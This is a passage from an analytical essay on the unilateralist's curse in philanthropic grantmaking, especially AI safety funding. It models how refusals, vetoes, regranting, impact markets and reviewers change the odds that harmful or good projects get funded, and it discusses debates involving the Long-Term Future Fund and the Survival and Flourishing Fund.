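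Measure value in units of $100,000, and let x be the next funder's own estimate and b the earlier funder's bar. On the same assumptions as before, the expected value after one refusal is:

x/2 − 0.41 × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (b − x/2)/1.22

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z. The expression after the minus sign is the discount for the refusal. It shrinks as the bar rises, because a funder with a high bar would refuse most projects. With an estimate of 1 and no other information, the expected value is 0.50. An earlier funder's refusal lowers it to 0.06 if that funder's bar was 0, but only to 0.27 if the bar was 1. The table gives the results in dollars for an estimate of $100,000.

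| What the next funder knows | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Nothing about other funders | $50,000 |
| One refusal, bar of $200,000 | $41,000 |
| One refusal, bar of $100,000 | $27,000 |
| One refusal, bar of $0 | $6,000 |
| Two refusals, both with a bar of $0 | −$21,000 |

A funder should decline a project if two other well-funded people have already refused it because each thought it harmful or worthless. A refusal from someone who ran out of money before reading the application should not affect the funder's decision.

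Real refusals are often hard to place in this table. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) described evaluating well over 100 charities for the fund in his spare time. He read most applications once and looked at only some of the linked documents. He knew he would run out of money before funding even the applications he found most exciting. He turned down many projects he would have liked to see funded, so a refusal from him was weak evidence of harm.

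The Long-Term Future Fund's managers approved of some projects that the fund didn't pay for. Nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to write publicly about them, and Habryka said that the managers often referred those they liked to private funders. Another funder who saw only that the fund hadn't paid could easily conclude that the managers had disapproved.

Funders can prevent that mistake by saying what they would have supported with more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, published a list of recommendations after its 2025 round beyond what its donor, Jaan Tallinn, was funding. A donor who finds a project on that list can infer that the evaluators valued it and that the obstacle was money. A project's absence is harder to interpret, because the evaluators may have thought it harmful or weak, or barely looked at it.

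Refusals also stop adding information once funders start copying one another. Suppose several funders consider a project in turn, and each learns who has already refused it. The project is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each funder forms an impression that is right 75% of the time. The first funder refuses if its impression is unfavourable. If the second funder's impression is favourable, the two impressions cancel out, and we assume the second funds the project.

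If the second funder also refuses, the third can infer that both earlier impressions were unfavourable. One favourable impression can't outweigh two unfavourable ones, so the third funder refuses whatever they think of the project, and so does everyone after them. If an applicant has ten refusals, only the first two depended on the funder's own impression of the project, and an eleventh funder who counted all ten would be far too pessimistic.

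Copying limits the curse in this example. A harmful project gets money 44% of the time however many funders there are, compared with 94% if ten funders each followed their own impression. But one in 16 good projects never gets money because it makes a poor impression on the first two funders. Zvi tried to pay less attention than other evaluators to who else had said yes or no, although he admitted that "at some point, you care anyway". That keeps his judgement more independent and so more useful to others, but he gives up evidence he could have used.

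### Whether one funder should decide

Having only one funder is the surest way to keep a refused project from finding a more optimistic one. In the earlier model, replacing five funders with one cuts the harmful video series' chance of being funded from 58% to 16%. A single funder can also compare every application and keep a record of what people have said in confidence about each applicant.

A sole funder who wrongly believes that videos never change minds will reject every video, however many good teams apply. The model understates this problem because it treats a funder's errors in judging different projects as independent. Other funders were sceptical when the Long-Term Future Fund first paid for Robert Miles's videos on AI safety. If one of them had controlled all the money, Miles might have found no support.

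A compromise is to let many funders choose projects on their merits, while one shared reviewer rules out those that look clearly harmful. Suppose any of five funders can back a project, but the reviewer blocks any project that the reviewer estimates would do more than $50,000 of harm. The harmful video series would then get funded about 18% of the time, nearly the same as with a lone funder. A series that would do the same amount of good would miss out 7% of the time instead of 16%, and a series that would do $200,000 of harm would get funded less than 1% of the time.

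This works because the reviewer has a narrower job than a central funder. They don't need to decide whether a project is the best use of money, and can let doubtful cases through for others to judge. It also depends on every funder respecting the reviewer's decision. If one of the five ignores it, the reviewer can't block the projects that funder likes.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the two

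The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets many people say yes but makes some decisions centrally. Most applications first go to its Speculators, each of whom can make grants alone. When Zvi took part in 2024, an applicant needed at least $10,000 from them to be sure of a place in the main round. Under the fund's 2026 rules, a Speculator's grant still guarantees entry. An evaluator, whom the fund calls a recommender, can also add an application directly, but this is rare. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculator's support.

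In the main round, twelve recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, then discuss and adjust their estimates. The donors then decide how much money each recommender controls. Software takes the recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 of that person's budget to the organisation they value most, given what each organisation has already received, until every budget is spent.

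As a result, an applicant mostly needs one recommender who strongly favors the project. Suppose eleven recommenders think a campaign would do harm and the twelfth ranks it first. The eleven can refuse to fund it from their own budgets and try to change the twelfth's mind. If they fail, the software will keep giving the twelfth's money to the campaign until the twelfth values something else more.

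The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommendations and shows how much of each came from three groups of recommenders: a main track of six people, a freedom track of three and a fairness track of three. Thirty of the 88 received all their money from a single track. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers do research in teams, received $200,000, all from the freedom track.

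A zero from the other tracks doesn't mean they objected. They may have liked AI Safety Camp but preferred to spend their limited budgets elsewhere, or assumed that someone else would pay. The figures show how often one group's enthusiasm was enough, but they don't show that any of the 30 grants was a mistake.

The fund also gives some weight to the group's overall opinion. In 2025 the software included a simulated recommender that used the equally weighted average of all twelve people's estimates and directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total. A project that most recommenders disliked would probably receive nothing from the simulated recommender, but it would keep whatever its champion had given it, because the fund adds the amounts together.

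Tallinn could make final adjustments to the 2025 grants, and Survival and Flourishing Corp can decline any grant it thinks too risky. These central checks on a largely decentralised system depend on Tallinn or the organisers noticing a problem that the champion has missed or dismissed.

The fund has more recently added matching pledges, under which it pays part of a grant only if outside donors also give. These pledges made up about 28% of the money recommended in 2025, and $110,000 of AI Safety Camp's $200,000. The fund says it wants to diversify funding and make organisations less dependent on it. A pledge may also protect against one recommender's mistake, because somebody else must decide to support the project before it receives the full amount. It protects less if outside donors treat the pledge as proof that the project is safe, or lower their standards because each dollar they give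 brings in another.

Letting applicants reapply can weaken the protection further. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders each round and tells returning applicants that the new ones "may have different opinions". This is fair to an applicant who was unlucky the first time, but it also gives a harmful project more chances to be approved. If one new judge assessed the harmful video series in each of three rounds, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them approved it.

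### Regranting

Regranting lets individuals make grants without a group decision. A regrantor can act in days and back someone whose work they know well, without explaining that knowledge to a committee. But each new regrantor is one more person who can approve a harmful project.

How much this matters depends on how accurate the regrantors' estimates are. If all 13 of Manifund's 2025 regrantors considered the harmful video series independently, at least one would fund it 89% of the time. If their estimates were typically off by $50,000 instead of $100,000, the figure would fall to 26%. Personal knowledge of the applicant could therefore make up for much of the added risk, if it improves the regrantor's judgement. Zvi felt most confident when someone he trusted vouched for a project or worked on it, but he said that this gave insiders an advantage over outsiders and that he didn't know how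 to fix it.

In practice, far fewer than 13 regrantors are likely to look at any one project. Many grants begin with a conversation between two people, and the other regrantors never hear about the project, so their silence isn't evidence that it is harmful, and they add little to the chance that it goes ahead.

The Speculators are regrantors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund whose budgets depend partly on their results. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to around $20 million. After each round, the fund adjusts their budgets through what it calls "impact futures". If the recommenders think highly of an organisation that a Speculator supported early, the Speculator gets back the money they granted, or more, to spend again. Speculators whose choices the recommenders don't rate highly gradually lose influence.

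In the 2025 results, seven of the 88 organisations had received more from Speculators than the recommenders later thought they should get. The excess totalled $590,000. The Secure AI Project, for example, had already received $520,000 when the recommenders settled on $383,000. These figures understate the disagreement between the two groups because they leave out organisations that a Speculator supported and the recommenders then rejected entirely.

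The adjustments encourage Speculators to ask what other people would think of a grant, which helps counter the curse. But if the only penalty for a bad grant is not getting the money back, a Speculator whose $20,000 grant does $1 million worth of harm loses no more than one whose $20,000 grant achieves nothing. A Speculator who wanted a larger budget would then have reason to look for possible successes and little reason to worry about possible harm.

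### Markets that reward past success

Critics of impact markets, a more ambitious system, made the same objection. *Impact Markets: The Annoying Details*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the system to venture capital for charity. The blog's writer was considering using it for a grants programme. The founder of a charitable project sells shares in it to investors, who hope to profit. If the project succeeds, a wealthy donor or foundation buys the shares to reward the good it has done. Someone with a plan to end malaria in Senegal could raise $1 million this way without first persuading a foundation that the plan would work.

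Shares in a project can't be worth less than nothing. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* points out that shares in a disastrous project and shares in a useless one would both be worthless. Investors would therefore treat great harm like an ordinary failure.

Suppose an outreach campaign costs $50,000. It has a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good, a 10% chance of doing $5 million worth of harm and an 80% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value before costs is $100,000 minus $500,000, or -$400,000. But investors expect to sell the shares for $1 million if the campaign does good, so the shares are worth $100,000 to them. They could pay for the whole campaign and double their money on average, even if everyone involved knew its expected value was negative.

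An impact market would also make the curse worse. With ordinary grants, a harmful project needs only one funder who overestimates it. In the market, investors can profit if just one later buyer is willing to overpay, so the price depends on the most generous buyer they expect to find. Careful buyers can't lower that price by refusing to buy. Investors can even profit from backing a project they correctly judge to be harmful, because it may succeed by luck.

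One proposed remedy is for buyers to pay no more than a project's expected value when it began. They would then pay nothing for the campaign above, even if it succeeded. The critics doubted that buyers would keep to this rule, because it is much simpler to pay for results they like. Hindsight is also a problem, because people who know a campaign went well tend to underestimate how risky it was at the start.

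Denis, Dony and Matt, who were building an impact market, replied that prizes already reward success without penalizing failure and don't routinely cause catastrophes. They also doubted that investors would risk much money on projects unlike the ones the main buyers said they wanted. This seems right for projects that nearly everyone would call dangerous. It is less convincing for outreach campaigns, which can look like what a buyer wants and still do harm that people disagree about.

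They also argued that the benefits could be large. If only one in ten projects succeeds and a foundation pays only for successes, it has a tenth as many projects to evaluate. Investors with different backgrounds and contacts could find good projects that a foundation would never hear about. As a safeguard, Denis and colleagues could delete listings or shut down the whole market. But making one team responsible for screening gives up some of the openness that makes the market attractive.

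Other people suggested ways to charge projects for harm. In one, a project would put up money as collateral, which a buyer could destroy if the project turned out badly. Investors in the campaign above expect an average profit of $50,000 and face a 10% chance of losing the collateral, so the collateral would have to exceed $500,000, ten times the campaign's cost, to deter them. Few small projects could raise that much, even if they posed almost no risk.

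Insurance would treat safe projects more fairly. A 10% chance of $5 million worth of harm costs $500,000 on average, so an insurer that had to cover all of the harm would charge at least that much for the campaign, and nobody would pay it. If the chance of harm were only 0.1%, the same cover would cost about $5,000 and the campaign could go ahead. One commenter explained that betting against the shares wouldn't help. A 10% chance of $1 million is worth $100,000 to an investor, so anyone who sells the shares for less can expect to lose money.

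Collateral and insurance both require someone to establish afterwards whether a project did harm and how much. This is feasible when a laboratory accident makes people ill, but much harder when a project damages a field's reputation.

Impact markets have remained small. Zvi wrote in 2024 that funders had shown little enthusiasm for rewarding past success on the scale needed. Ordinary funders can still have a milder form of the problem. If a funder values its successes the way Manifund valued its early grant to Timaeus, but counts a harmful grant as a loss of only the money it spent, it will overrate its riskiest decisions.

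### What new donors change

Fortunes made in AI could greatly increase both the number of people who can fund a small project and the amount they can spend. These two changes affect the risk differently.

Scarce money has screened out harmful projects as a side effect. A fund that can afford only its best applications rejects a project with modest benefits and some risk without having to decide whether it would do harm. Bergal gave roughly this description of many of the policy projects that the Long-Term Future Fund turned down. When money is plentiful, funders lower their standards and reject such a project only if someone recognises the danger.

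The table shows both effects for the video series that would do $100,000 of harm. A bar of $100,000 represents funders who are short of money, and a bar of zero those who can afford anything they think worthwhile.

| Independent funders | Harmful series gets money, bar of $100,000 | Harmful series gets money, bar of $0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 58% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% |

Doubling the number of funders roughly doubles the risk when money is scarce, but lowering the bar raises it much more. With five funders and the higher bar, a series that would do $100,000 worth of good goes unfunded only 3% of the time, so lowering the bar would help little with projects of that size. It would help more with smaller projects, which a high bar often excludes even when they are safe.

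When funders have plenty of money, a refusal also gives the next funder more reason to suspect a problem with the project, because a shortage of cash is less likely to explain it. New donors are the least likely to hear of these refusals. They may not know which funds have considered a project, or that they can ask, and an applicant has little reason to mention being turned down.

Many new donors may rely on advisers instead of judging applications themselves. If five new donors join a field of five independent funders and all follow the same adviser, the number of independent judgements rises from five to six. With a bar of zero, the chance that someone pays for the harmful series is then about 65%, compared with 82% if all ten judged independently. The newcomers would also share the adviser's blind spots, so a project that the adviser failed to understand would lose five possible supporters.

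## Vetoes and the complaint that caution blocks useful work

An adviser whom several donors trust can stop a project alone, even if everyone else involved thinks it would do good. This is a spoiler case, the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic judge decides whether the project goes ahead, rather than the most optimistic.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the spoiler case with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed dead. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains some vetoes, but others may come from honest disagreement about the common good. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued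 that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

### What each extra yes costs

The spoiler case is mathematically the ordinary curse "with merely the sign reversed". The lowest of five independent estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low. If estimates are typically off by $100,000, a project that would do $100,000 worth of good will tend to look slightly harmful to the most pessimistic of five judges.

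In the table, five independent judges consider one project that would do $100,000 worth of harm (V* = −1) and another that would do $100,000 worth of good (V* = +1). Each judge votes yes if their own estimate is above zero.

| Yes votes needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any judge can start it) | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 97% |
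| 4 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 (any judge can stop it) | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring a second approval removes most of the danger with almost no downside. Once four approvals are required, the harmful project already has almost no chance of going ahead, so adding a fifth mainly halves the chance of the good one.

Shared errors weaken this effect, as they weaken the ordinary curse. If half the variance in the judges' errors comes from a common source, the good project gets past all five judges about 59% of the time.

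Veto holders can also correct for their own power. Under the assumptions used earlier to find the best bar, four people who can each block a project should do so only if they expect it to do more than $100,000 of harm. They would then block the good project 9% of the time, compared with 50% if each vetoed anything that looked harmful at all. They would let the harmful one through 6% of the time. This supports the Long-Term Future Fund's practice of expecting a strong reason before one manager vetoed another's grant.

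### How many yes votes to require

The best approval rule depends on the mix of applications. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out the simplest case, in which two people judge each project. Requiring one yes gives a different result from requiring two only when the judges disagree, so the choice between the rules depends only on the projects they disagree about.

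Let a be the share of projects that are good, x₁ the benefit of a good project and x₂ the damage from a harmful one. Each judge approves a good project with probability p₁ and a harmful one with probability p₂. Requiring both judges to agree is better when:

(1 − a) × x₂ × p₂(1 − p₂) > a × x₁ × p₁(1 − p₁)

The left side measures the harm in projects that split the judges, and the right side measures the good in them. Suppose two strict judges each approve 60% of good projects and 5% of harmful ones. Requiring both approvals instead of one is worthwhile only if the proposed projects contain more than about five times as much potential harm as potential good. If the judges are lenient, and each approves 95% of good projects and 40% of harmful ones, requiring both approvals is worthwhile unless the potential good is more than about five times the potential harm. If a fund already hires cautious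 managers, giving each of them a veto probably duplicates that caution.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of any size. Call the total potential harm in the pile, divided by the total potential good, the harm ratio. A project with k yes votes from five judges should go ahead if:

(p₁/p₂)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))^(5 − k) > harm ratio

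For the five judges in the first table, p₁ is 84% and p₂ is 16%. Each yes multiplies the odds that a project is good by 5.3, and each no divides them by the same number. The next table gives the best rule for different piles.

| Harm ratio | Yes votes to require |
|---|---|
| Below 1/149 | 1 |
| 1/149 to 1/5.3 | 2 |
| 1/5.3 to 5.3 | 3 |
| 5.3 to 149 | 4 |
| Above 149 | 5 |

At the far ends, above about 4,200 or below 1/4,200, the judges should refuse everything or fund everything without looking.

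If half the applications are harmful, giving each of the five judges a veto makes sense only when a harmful project does at least 149 times as much damage as a good one does good. A proposal to publish instructions for making a dangerous virus might meet that condition, but a proposal for a student group almost certainly wouldn't. The calculation also assumes that large harms are no easier to spot than small ones. If they are easier to spot, there is even less need for unanimity.

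A veto does less damage when it binds only one of several funds. In their 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz describe an arrangement in which a project can try several groups of judges and needs unanimous approval from only one. With three funds of two managers each, and the same error rates as before, the good project is funded 97.5% of the time and the harmful one 7%. With only one such fund, the good project would be funded 71% of the time.

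This protection weakens if the funds consult the same people. If each of the three funds has one manager of its own and all three rely on the same outside expert, the good project's chance falls to 84%, because the expert can block it at every fund. AI policy had few experienced advisers when funders began to consult them, so three funds that refused the same applicant may sometimes have been relying on the same objection.

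### Hilton's complaint

In the 2022 post *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Sam Hilton, who had worked on policy in Britain and received a grant from the fund in 2019, accused the fund of blocking good work. Hilton knew of five applicants the fund had refused: a person at an established think tank, three groups that wanted to start think tanks, and one that planned a mass campaign. All five seemed competent to Hilton.

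Applicants also reported feedback they couldn't use. Some heard that the fund saw high downside risks but couldn't say what they were. Others heard that an anonymous person had vetoed the grant, or that the project might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the fund came to dislike it.

Hilton suspected that the fund gave vetoes to several outside experts. If each expert vetoed different things, a project would face a higher bar than any one of them intended. One manager doubted this had much effect, since the fund seldom asked more than one or two experts, but conceded that the fund seemed to ask more experts about policy grants than about others, and that some of the effect might be real.

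On the error rates used above, one expert would wrongly stop 16% of good projects, two would stop 29% and five would stop 58%. The manager's answer therefore rules out the worst version of Hilton's story, in which nearly every project is vetoed. But Asya Bergal, the fund's head, had found that policy experts often disagreed. If each of two experts wrongly objected to 40% of good projects, only 36% would get past both.

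Hilton also accused funders of ignoring the risks of not funding. Money can make a project safer, for instance by paying for someone skilled in communications. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of doing $500,000 in harm, and a specialist who costs $20,000 would halve that chance. Hiring the specialist would prevent $25,000 in expected harm, so a larger grant would be safer and better value. Without funding, a group may also miss a moment when governments are ready to listen, as they were about pandemics when COVID-19 arrived.

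Funders and policy workers also disagreed about which people were safe to back. Hilton thought funders wanted very senior people they already knew well, with perhaps 20 years' experience. Policy workers pointed out that senior people often bring political baggage, whereas a junior person can work without attracting attention. Bergal thought 20 years was too high a bar.

### Whether the refused projects were any good

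Bergal's main defence was that the refused projects offered little benefit. Many were in AI policy, where Bergal saw few good concrete proposals to put to governments. An applicant told only about the risk may not realise that the benefits of a stronger proposal would have outweighed it.

Hilton later added to the thread that the two of them had been talking about different things. None of the refused applications Hilton knew of had focused on AI. Hilton also pointed to a database of more than 250 policy proposals on extinction risks, and in two years of policy work had never run short of low-risk recommendations. So Bergal's defence may be right about the applications Bergal had in mind but have little bearing on Hilton's five. Hilton did agree that AI policy work in Britain had a very small chance of reducing the danger from AI.

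The thread didn't settle whether the fund had been right to refuse these projects. Hilton called the evidence circumstantial and accepted that the five might have been net-negative. One of them later got money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so another funder disagreed, but that doesn't establish who was right.

One would expect a careful fund, as well as a timid one, to refuse five competent-looking applicants. Suppose a fund refuses 16% of good projects and 84% of harmful ones. If half of all applications are harmful, 16% of its refusals are mistakes. If a quarter are harmful, the figure rises to 36%, and if only a tenth are harmful, it reaches 63%. The fund is equally accurate in all three cases. To judge its refusals, an outsider would need to know what share of applications were harmful, which funders and applicants disagree about.

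Later evidence would help only if someone followed up the refused projects. A project that is abandoned after a refusal produces no results, and one that finds other funding may change its plans, perhaps because of the refusal. A fund that reviews only the grants it made can find out that it was too generous, but it gets little evidence that it was too strict.

### Why funders give vague reasons

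A funder can know that a project isn't worth funding well before knowing whether it would do harm. A commenter in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, a record of a 2023 debate, explained that a grantmaker starts with a wide range of possible values for a project, narrows the range by studying the project, and stops once the whole range falls below what the fund requires.

For example, a fund might require a project to be worth at least $200,000. After an hour, the grantmaker thinks the project is worth somewhere between a $150,000 loss and a $150,000 gain. Even the top of that range is too low, so the grantmaker can already refuse the project, and ten more hours of checking whether it is harmful wouldn't change the decision. If the fund then says that the project has risks the fund can't specify, it may be honestly reporting where the grantmaker stopped.

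Other reasons are more personal. A grantmaker may like an idea but think the applicant untrustworthy, or likely to carry it out so badly that nobody could try again. Telling the applicant this may make an enemy and gains the grantmaker nothing. The Long-Term Future Fund also kept some reasons private to protect people who had spoken in confidence.

That explains the vagueness, but an applicant who doesn't know what the danger is can't reduce it. In the thread about Hilton's post, one commenter suggested asking expert advisers whether they were willing to be named. Those who agreed could be held accountable for their advice, and the rest could stay anonymous.

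A fund can also explain its decisions without identifying anyone. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* gives a fictionalised list of applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. Applicants can see from such a list roughly where the bar is, but they can't learn from it why their own project was rejected.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay in defence of acting alone, asks people who urge inaction to argue from specific harms instead of general rules of thumb. This is reasonable to ask of someone who uses a veto. A manager who prefers to spend the fund's money elsewhere owes less of an explanation, because this leaves other funders free to support the project.

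### When a warning works as a veto

Zack M. Davis applied the spoiler case to censorship in a 2020 post, *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*. A heckler's veto usually means stopping a speech by shouting or taking loud offence. Davis had seen people cite the curse as a reason to suppress writing, and suspected that some of them wanted to protect a group's power. A blogger who publishes something that others think dangerous acts alone, but so does a reviewer who censors the post when any one member of a panel can do so.

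Commenters accepted the parallel but questioned how much followed from it. One noted that Bostrom and colleagues had already made the point fairly prominently, and that reviewers could simply take a vote. Davis had suggested something similar, since LessWrong readers vote posts up or down. But votes come too late for some harms, such as the publication of someone's home address. They also help little when only experts can see the danger, unless the experts explain it, and experts who explain why nobody should read a post can look like hecklers.

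Another commenter noted that vetoes vary in strength. When one member of the Security Council blocks a resolution, a group of countries can often go ahead anyway. Similarly, a manager's veto at one fund may only send an applicant to the next fund. A warning to every funder is much closer to a true veto.

This became a practical question in 2023, when Kat Woods of Nonlinear announced a programme that would show each application to a network of more than 50 funders. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, raised the unilateralist's curse as a concern. In Zabel's experience, a substantial fraction of rejected applications, though very far from all, seemed harmful in expectation.

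Woods replied that the network would probably include channels where funders could share concerns about applicants. Most small donors were already giving without knowing what anyone else thought, so the network might weaken the curse. This is plausible, but one funder's warning in such a channel could also stop a project from being funded. If the other 49 funders treat any warning as decisive, each funder has a veto, even though the network was built to give applicants 50 chances at funding. If each funder independently saw harm in a good project by mistake only 2% of the time, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them warned against it.

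The outcome depends on how funders respond to a warning. They can treat it as one more piece of evidence and ask for the reasons, or they can simply avoid the project. Fear of being blamed for ignoring the warning pushes them towards avoiding the project, especially if they have other good ones to fund.

### Who gains from caution

Two people who replied to Zabel thought the curse had become an argument for concentrating power. Larissa had heard it used to keep decisions within a small group whose record didn't clearly justify the trust. Larissa added that the people in effective altruism who warned most often about other people's projects had since done the most harm themselves. Kerry thought the argument had steered money towards Open Philanthropy and its allies, and objected that Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI.

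These replies identify a problem that the mathematical model leaves out. The model's judges share a goal, so any of them could be trusted equally with a veto. Veto holders who also have allies and reputations to protect may block rivals as well as harmful projects, and outsiders can't easily tell which they are doing when the reasons are secret. The replies don't show that Zabel was wrong about the applications, since a self-interested person can still give a correct warning.

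Woods also doubted that anyone could be confident enough to stop others from considering a project. Woods thought it would be rare for more than half of 100 informed people in effective altruism to call an idea net-negative. That is a good reason to distrust a single veto but a weaker reason to go ahead, since rare but severe failures can still make a project net-negative.

### Speed against caution

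One participant in the same debate thought that powerful AI might arrive so soon that funders should lower their bar and worry less about downside risks, especially if campaigners had only months to secure a pause in AI development. Another answered that hurried, poorly informed campaigns could create opposition to better efforts later, and had more hope for narrow proposals that experts had worked out and governments could verify.

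Their disagreement was partly about what would happen without new campaigns. The cautious participant thought that existing work on safety standards and computing power was going well, so a clumsy campaign could spoil a lot of progress. Someone who expects those efforts to fail would see less to lose from a risky campaign.

Urgency can also be a reason for more care, because if there is time for only one serious attempt to persuade a government, a bad attempt can't be repaired. Short timelines are therefore a much clearer reason to decide quickly on projects that can fail harmlessly, such as a course or a research tool, than to approve a national campaign quickly.

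Funders disagreed about whether a lack of money was holding back good work. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, thought that many of the projects existing funders passed over had little upside or looked net-negative. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants there, named several ways to spend more and was confident that some projects below the current bar were good. The bar had been lower a year earlier. If Larsen was right, the fund was refusing some safe and useful projects because it had less money, and judging risk better would not have got them funded.

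### Informal judgement and its defenders

The same complaint came up again in 2025, with more documentation. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, stopped work that year because it could no longer pay its staff. Its executive director published a long critique of the funders that had turned it down, along with some of their letters.

Open Philanthropy had written that it doubted the group's political skills and found the group's lobbying record better than expected but not strong enough. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had praised the group but preferred other projects. The Long-Term Future Fund had sent a standard refusal, explaining that it had too many applications to give feedback. None of the letters contained scores or measurable targets, so the director couldn't tell how many meetings with officials, or changes to bills, would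 have been enough.

The director had previously managed funding competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew in advance how many points each result would earn. AI safety funders relied on informal judgement, which the director thought made them favour people like themselves. By the director's count, the grantmaking teams at five large funders had nearly four people with research backgrounds for every one with experience of political advocacy. That ratio depends on how the director classified careers and on the partial credit the director gave for shorter experience.

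Funders gave several answers. One grantmaker had come to think that nobody could correctly calculate the cost-effectiveness of such projects, so funders mostly had to make their best guess. Another feared that groups would game explicit targets. For example, a group scored on its meetings with Congress could arrange hundreds of pointless ones. A third thought that public complaints would make it harder to recruit the politically experienced staff the director wanted funders to hire.

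The director was judging decisions that had closed the director's own organisation. The letters show how little an applicant can learn from a refusal, even after months of discussion, though not that the decisions were wrong. The director's strongest point is that written criteria would make funders notice what they were weighing. For a risky project, even rough answers on a form about who might be harmed, how and how badly would be a modest improvement on a general impression.

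Scoring projects with points would still require judgement, though. The Long-Term Future Fund already asked managers to score applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold. As money grew scarcer, that threshold rose from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9. Suppose two managers gave a project 4 and a third gave it 0. The average of 2.7 would have passed under the old threshold but failed under the new one. The third manager's score would then have had the effect of a veto, even though that manager hadn't objected to the grant.

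### Projects that never reach a funder

Caution may do the most harm to people who never apply for funding. Akash, who posted the 2023 debate, noted that many grants from FTX's regranting programme had gone to projects that the Long-Term Future Fund would also have supported. The recipients would never have thought to apply to the fund, and got money because regrantors went looking for them.

A fund's reputation for refusing risky work can stop projects it never vetoed, because founders who expect a veto may not apply. Hilton advised policy applicants to stop applying to the fund and try others, and had the impression in 2021 that many talented people weren't starting projects because they believed there was no money.

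Warnings about downside risk can also worsen the mix of applications a fund receives. Suppose 60 people have good ideas and 40 have harmful ones. The fund's warnings deter half of the first group, who are conscientious enough to listen, but only a tenth of the second. The fund then receives 30 good applications and 36 harmful ones. Its managers could truthfully report that most applications look harmful, even though their own warnings helped cause this. Sah and Stiglitz noted that the mix of projects an organisation sees depends partly on how likely it is to accept them.

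Managers can also hold back before anyone objects. Parikh did this while leading the Long-Term Future Fund, to suit its parent charity. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the legally complex grants included some to individuals, some to companies and some for work close to policy. A record of refusals would not include projects that a manager had learned not to consider.

Delay stops other projects. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund was uncertain about its future income and put on hold about 40% of the grants that had passed its bar. One person who applied in April waited more than four months and sent two emails without a reply before the fund apologised. If a project loses a tenth of its remaining value each month, it loses about a third over four months. EA Funds says that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead, and that a first grant of $25,000 often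 decides whether a pilot happens.

People whom funders already know suffer less from this caution. They hear which projects are welcome, and somebody can vouch for them if an adviser has doubts. An outsider with the same plan has no one to correct a bad first impression. Funders naturally want someone familiar in charge of a project that seems risky, so they ask newcomers for a track record that newcomers can't build without a grant.

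Caution about contact with officials may also have favoured research over action. A paper can be wrong without offending a minister, and a fund that therefore sets a higher bar for meetings will get more papers. Hilton worried that this would produce a culture that studied problems and never acted on them. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an account from December 2023, gives some support to this worry. Its author asked other people in AI governance for advice and found that the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, although many thought such contact was important and neglected.

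The author consulted between 10 and 20 people before starting, and then held between 50 and 70 meetings. Caution here took the form of advice, and the work still went ahead. By 2025, Open Philanthropy could tell the Center for AI Policy that several advocacy groups were doing great work and that donors couldn't support them all. Refusing one more group did less harm by then than it would have in 2022, when, without that group, an official might have heard from nobody in the field.

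Some funders publish figures on refusals, but these are weak evidence about caution. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a programme open to many causes, run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, funded 42 of 654 applications. The programme turned down many ideas that it considered great, sometimes for lack of money and sometimes because nobody could study them closely enough to feel comfortable. Excessive caution would be hardest to see in the ideas refused for the second reason, because the evaluators had found no particular harm but had run out of time to rule it out.

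## Ways to correct for the curse and the objections to them

Community builders can resolve some doubts about a project before seeking funding. The best-known advice for doing so is the principle of conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues proposed along with the curse. Under this principle, people who act for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to start or block a project alone, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often or too rarely.

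An organiser in a country with five AI safety groups might want to run a national tour of public talks on the dangers of AI. Any of the five groups could launch such a tour. If it went badly, journalists and officials might become warier of all five.

### Share, adjust or defer

The organiser could start by sharing information with other groups. Another group may have held similar talks and drawn hostile press, or may know a journalist preparing a critical article. But talking takes time, and the organiser may not know who else is considering a tour. People also often disagree after hearing the same facts. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they begin with the same assumptions and their conclusions are common knowledge. Real organisers begin with different assumptions, so they may still disagree after discussion.

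The organiser could also adjust their own estimate, by asking what the tour would be worth if the other four groups had all decided against it, or by setting a higher bar. This requires no conversation, and it stops the risk from growing with the size of the group, but it doesn't remove the risk. According to the formulas in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, the perfectly rational scientists in the virus example would still publish a harmful finding about 43% of the time, whether there were three of them or three thousand.

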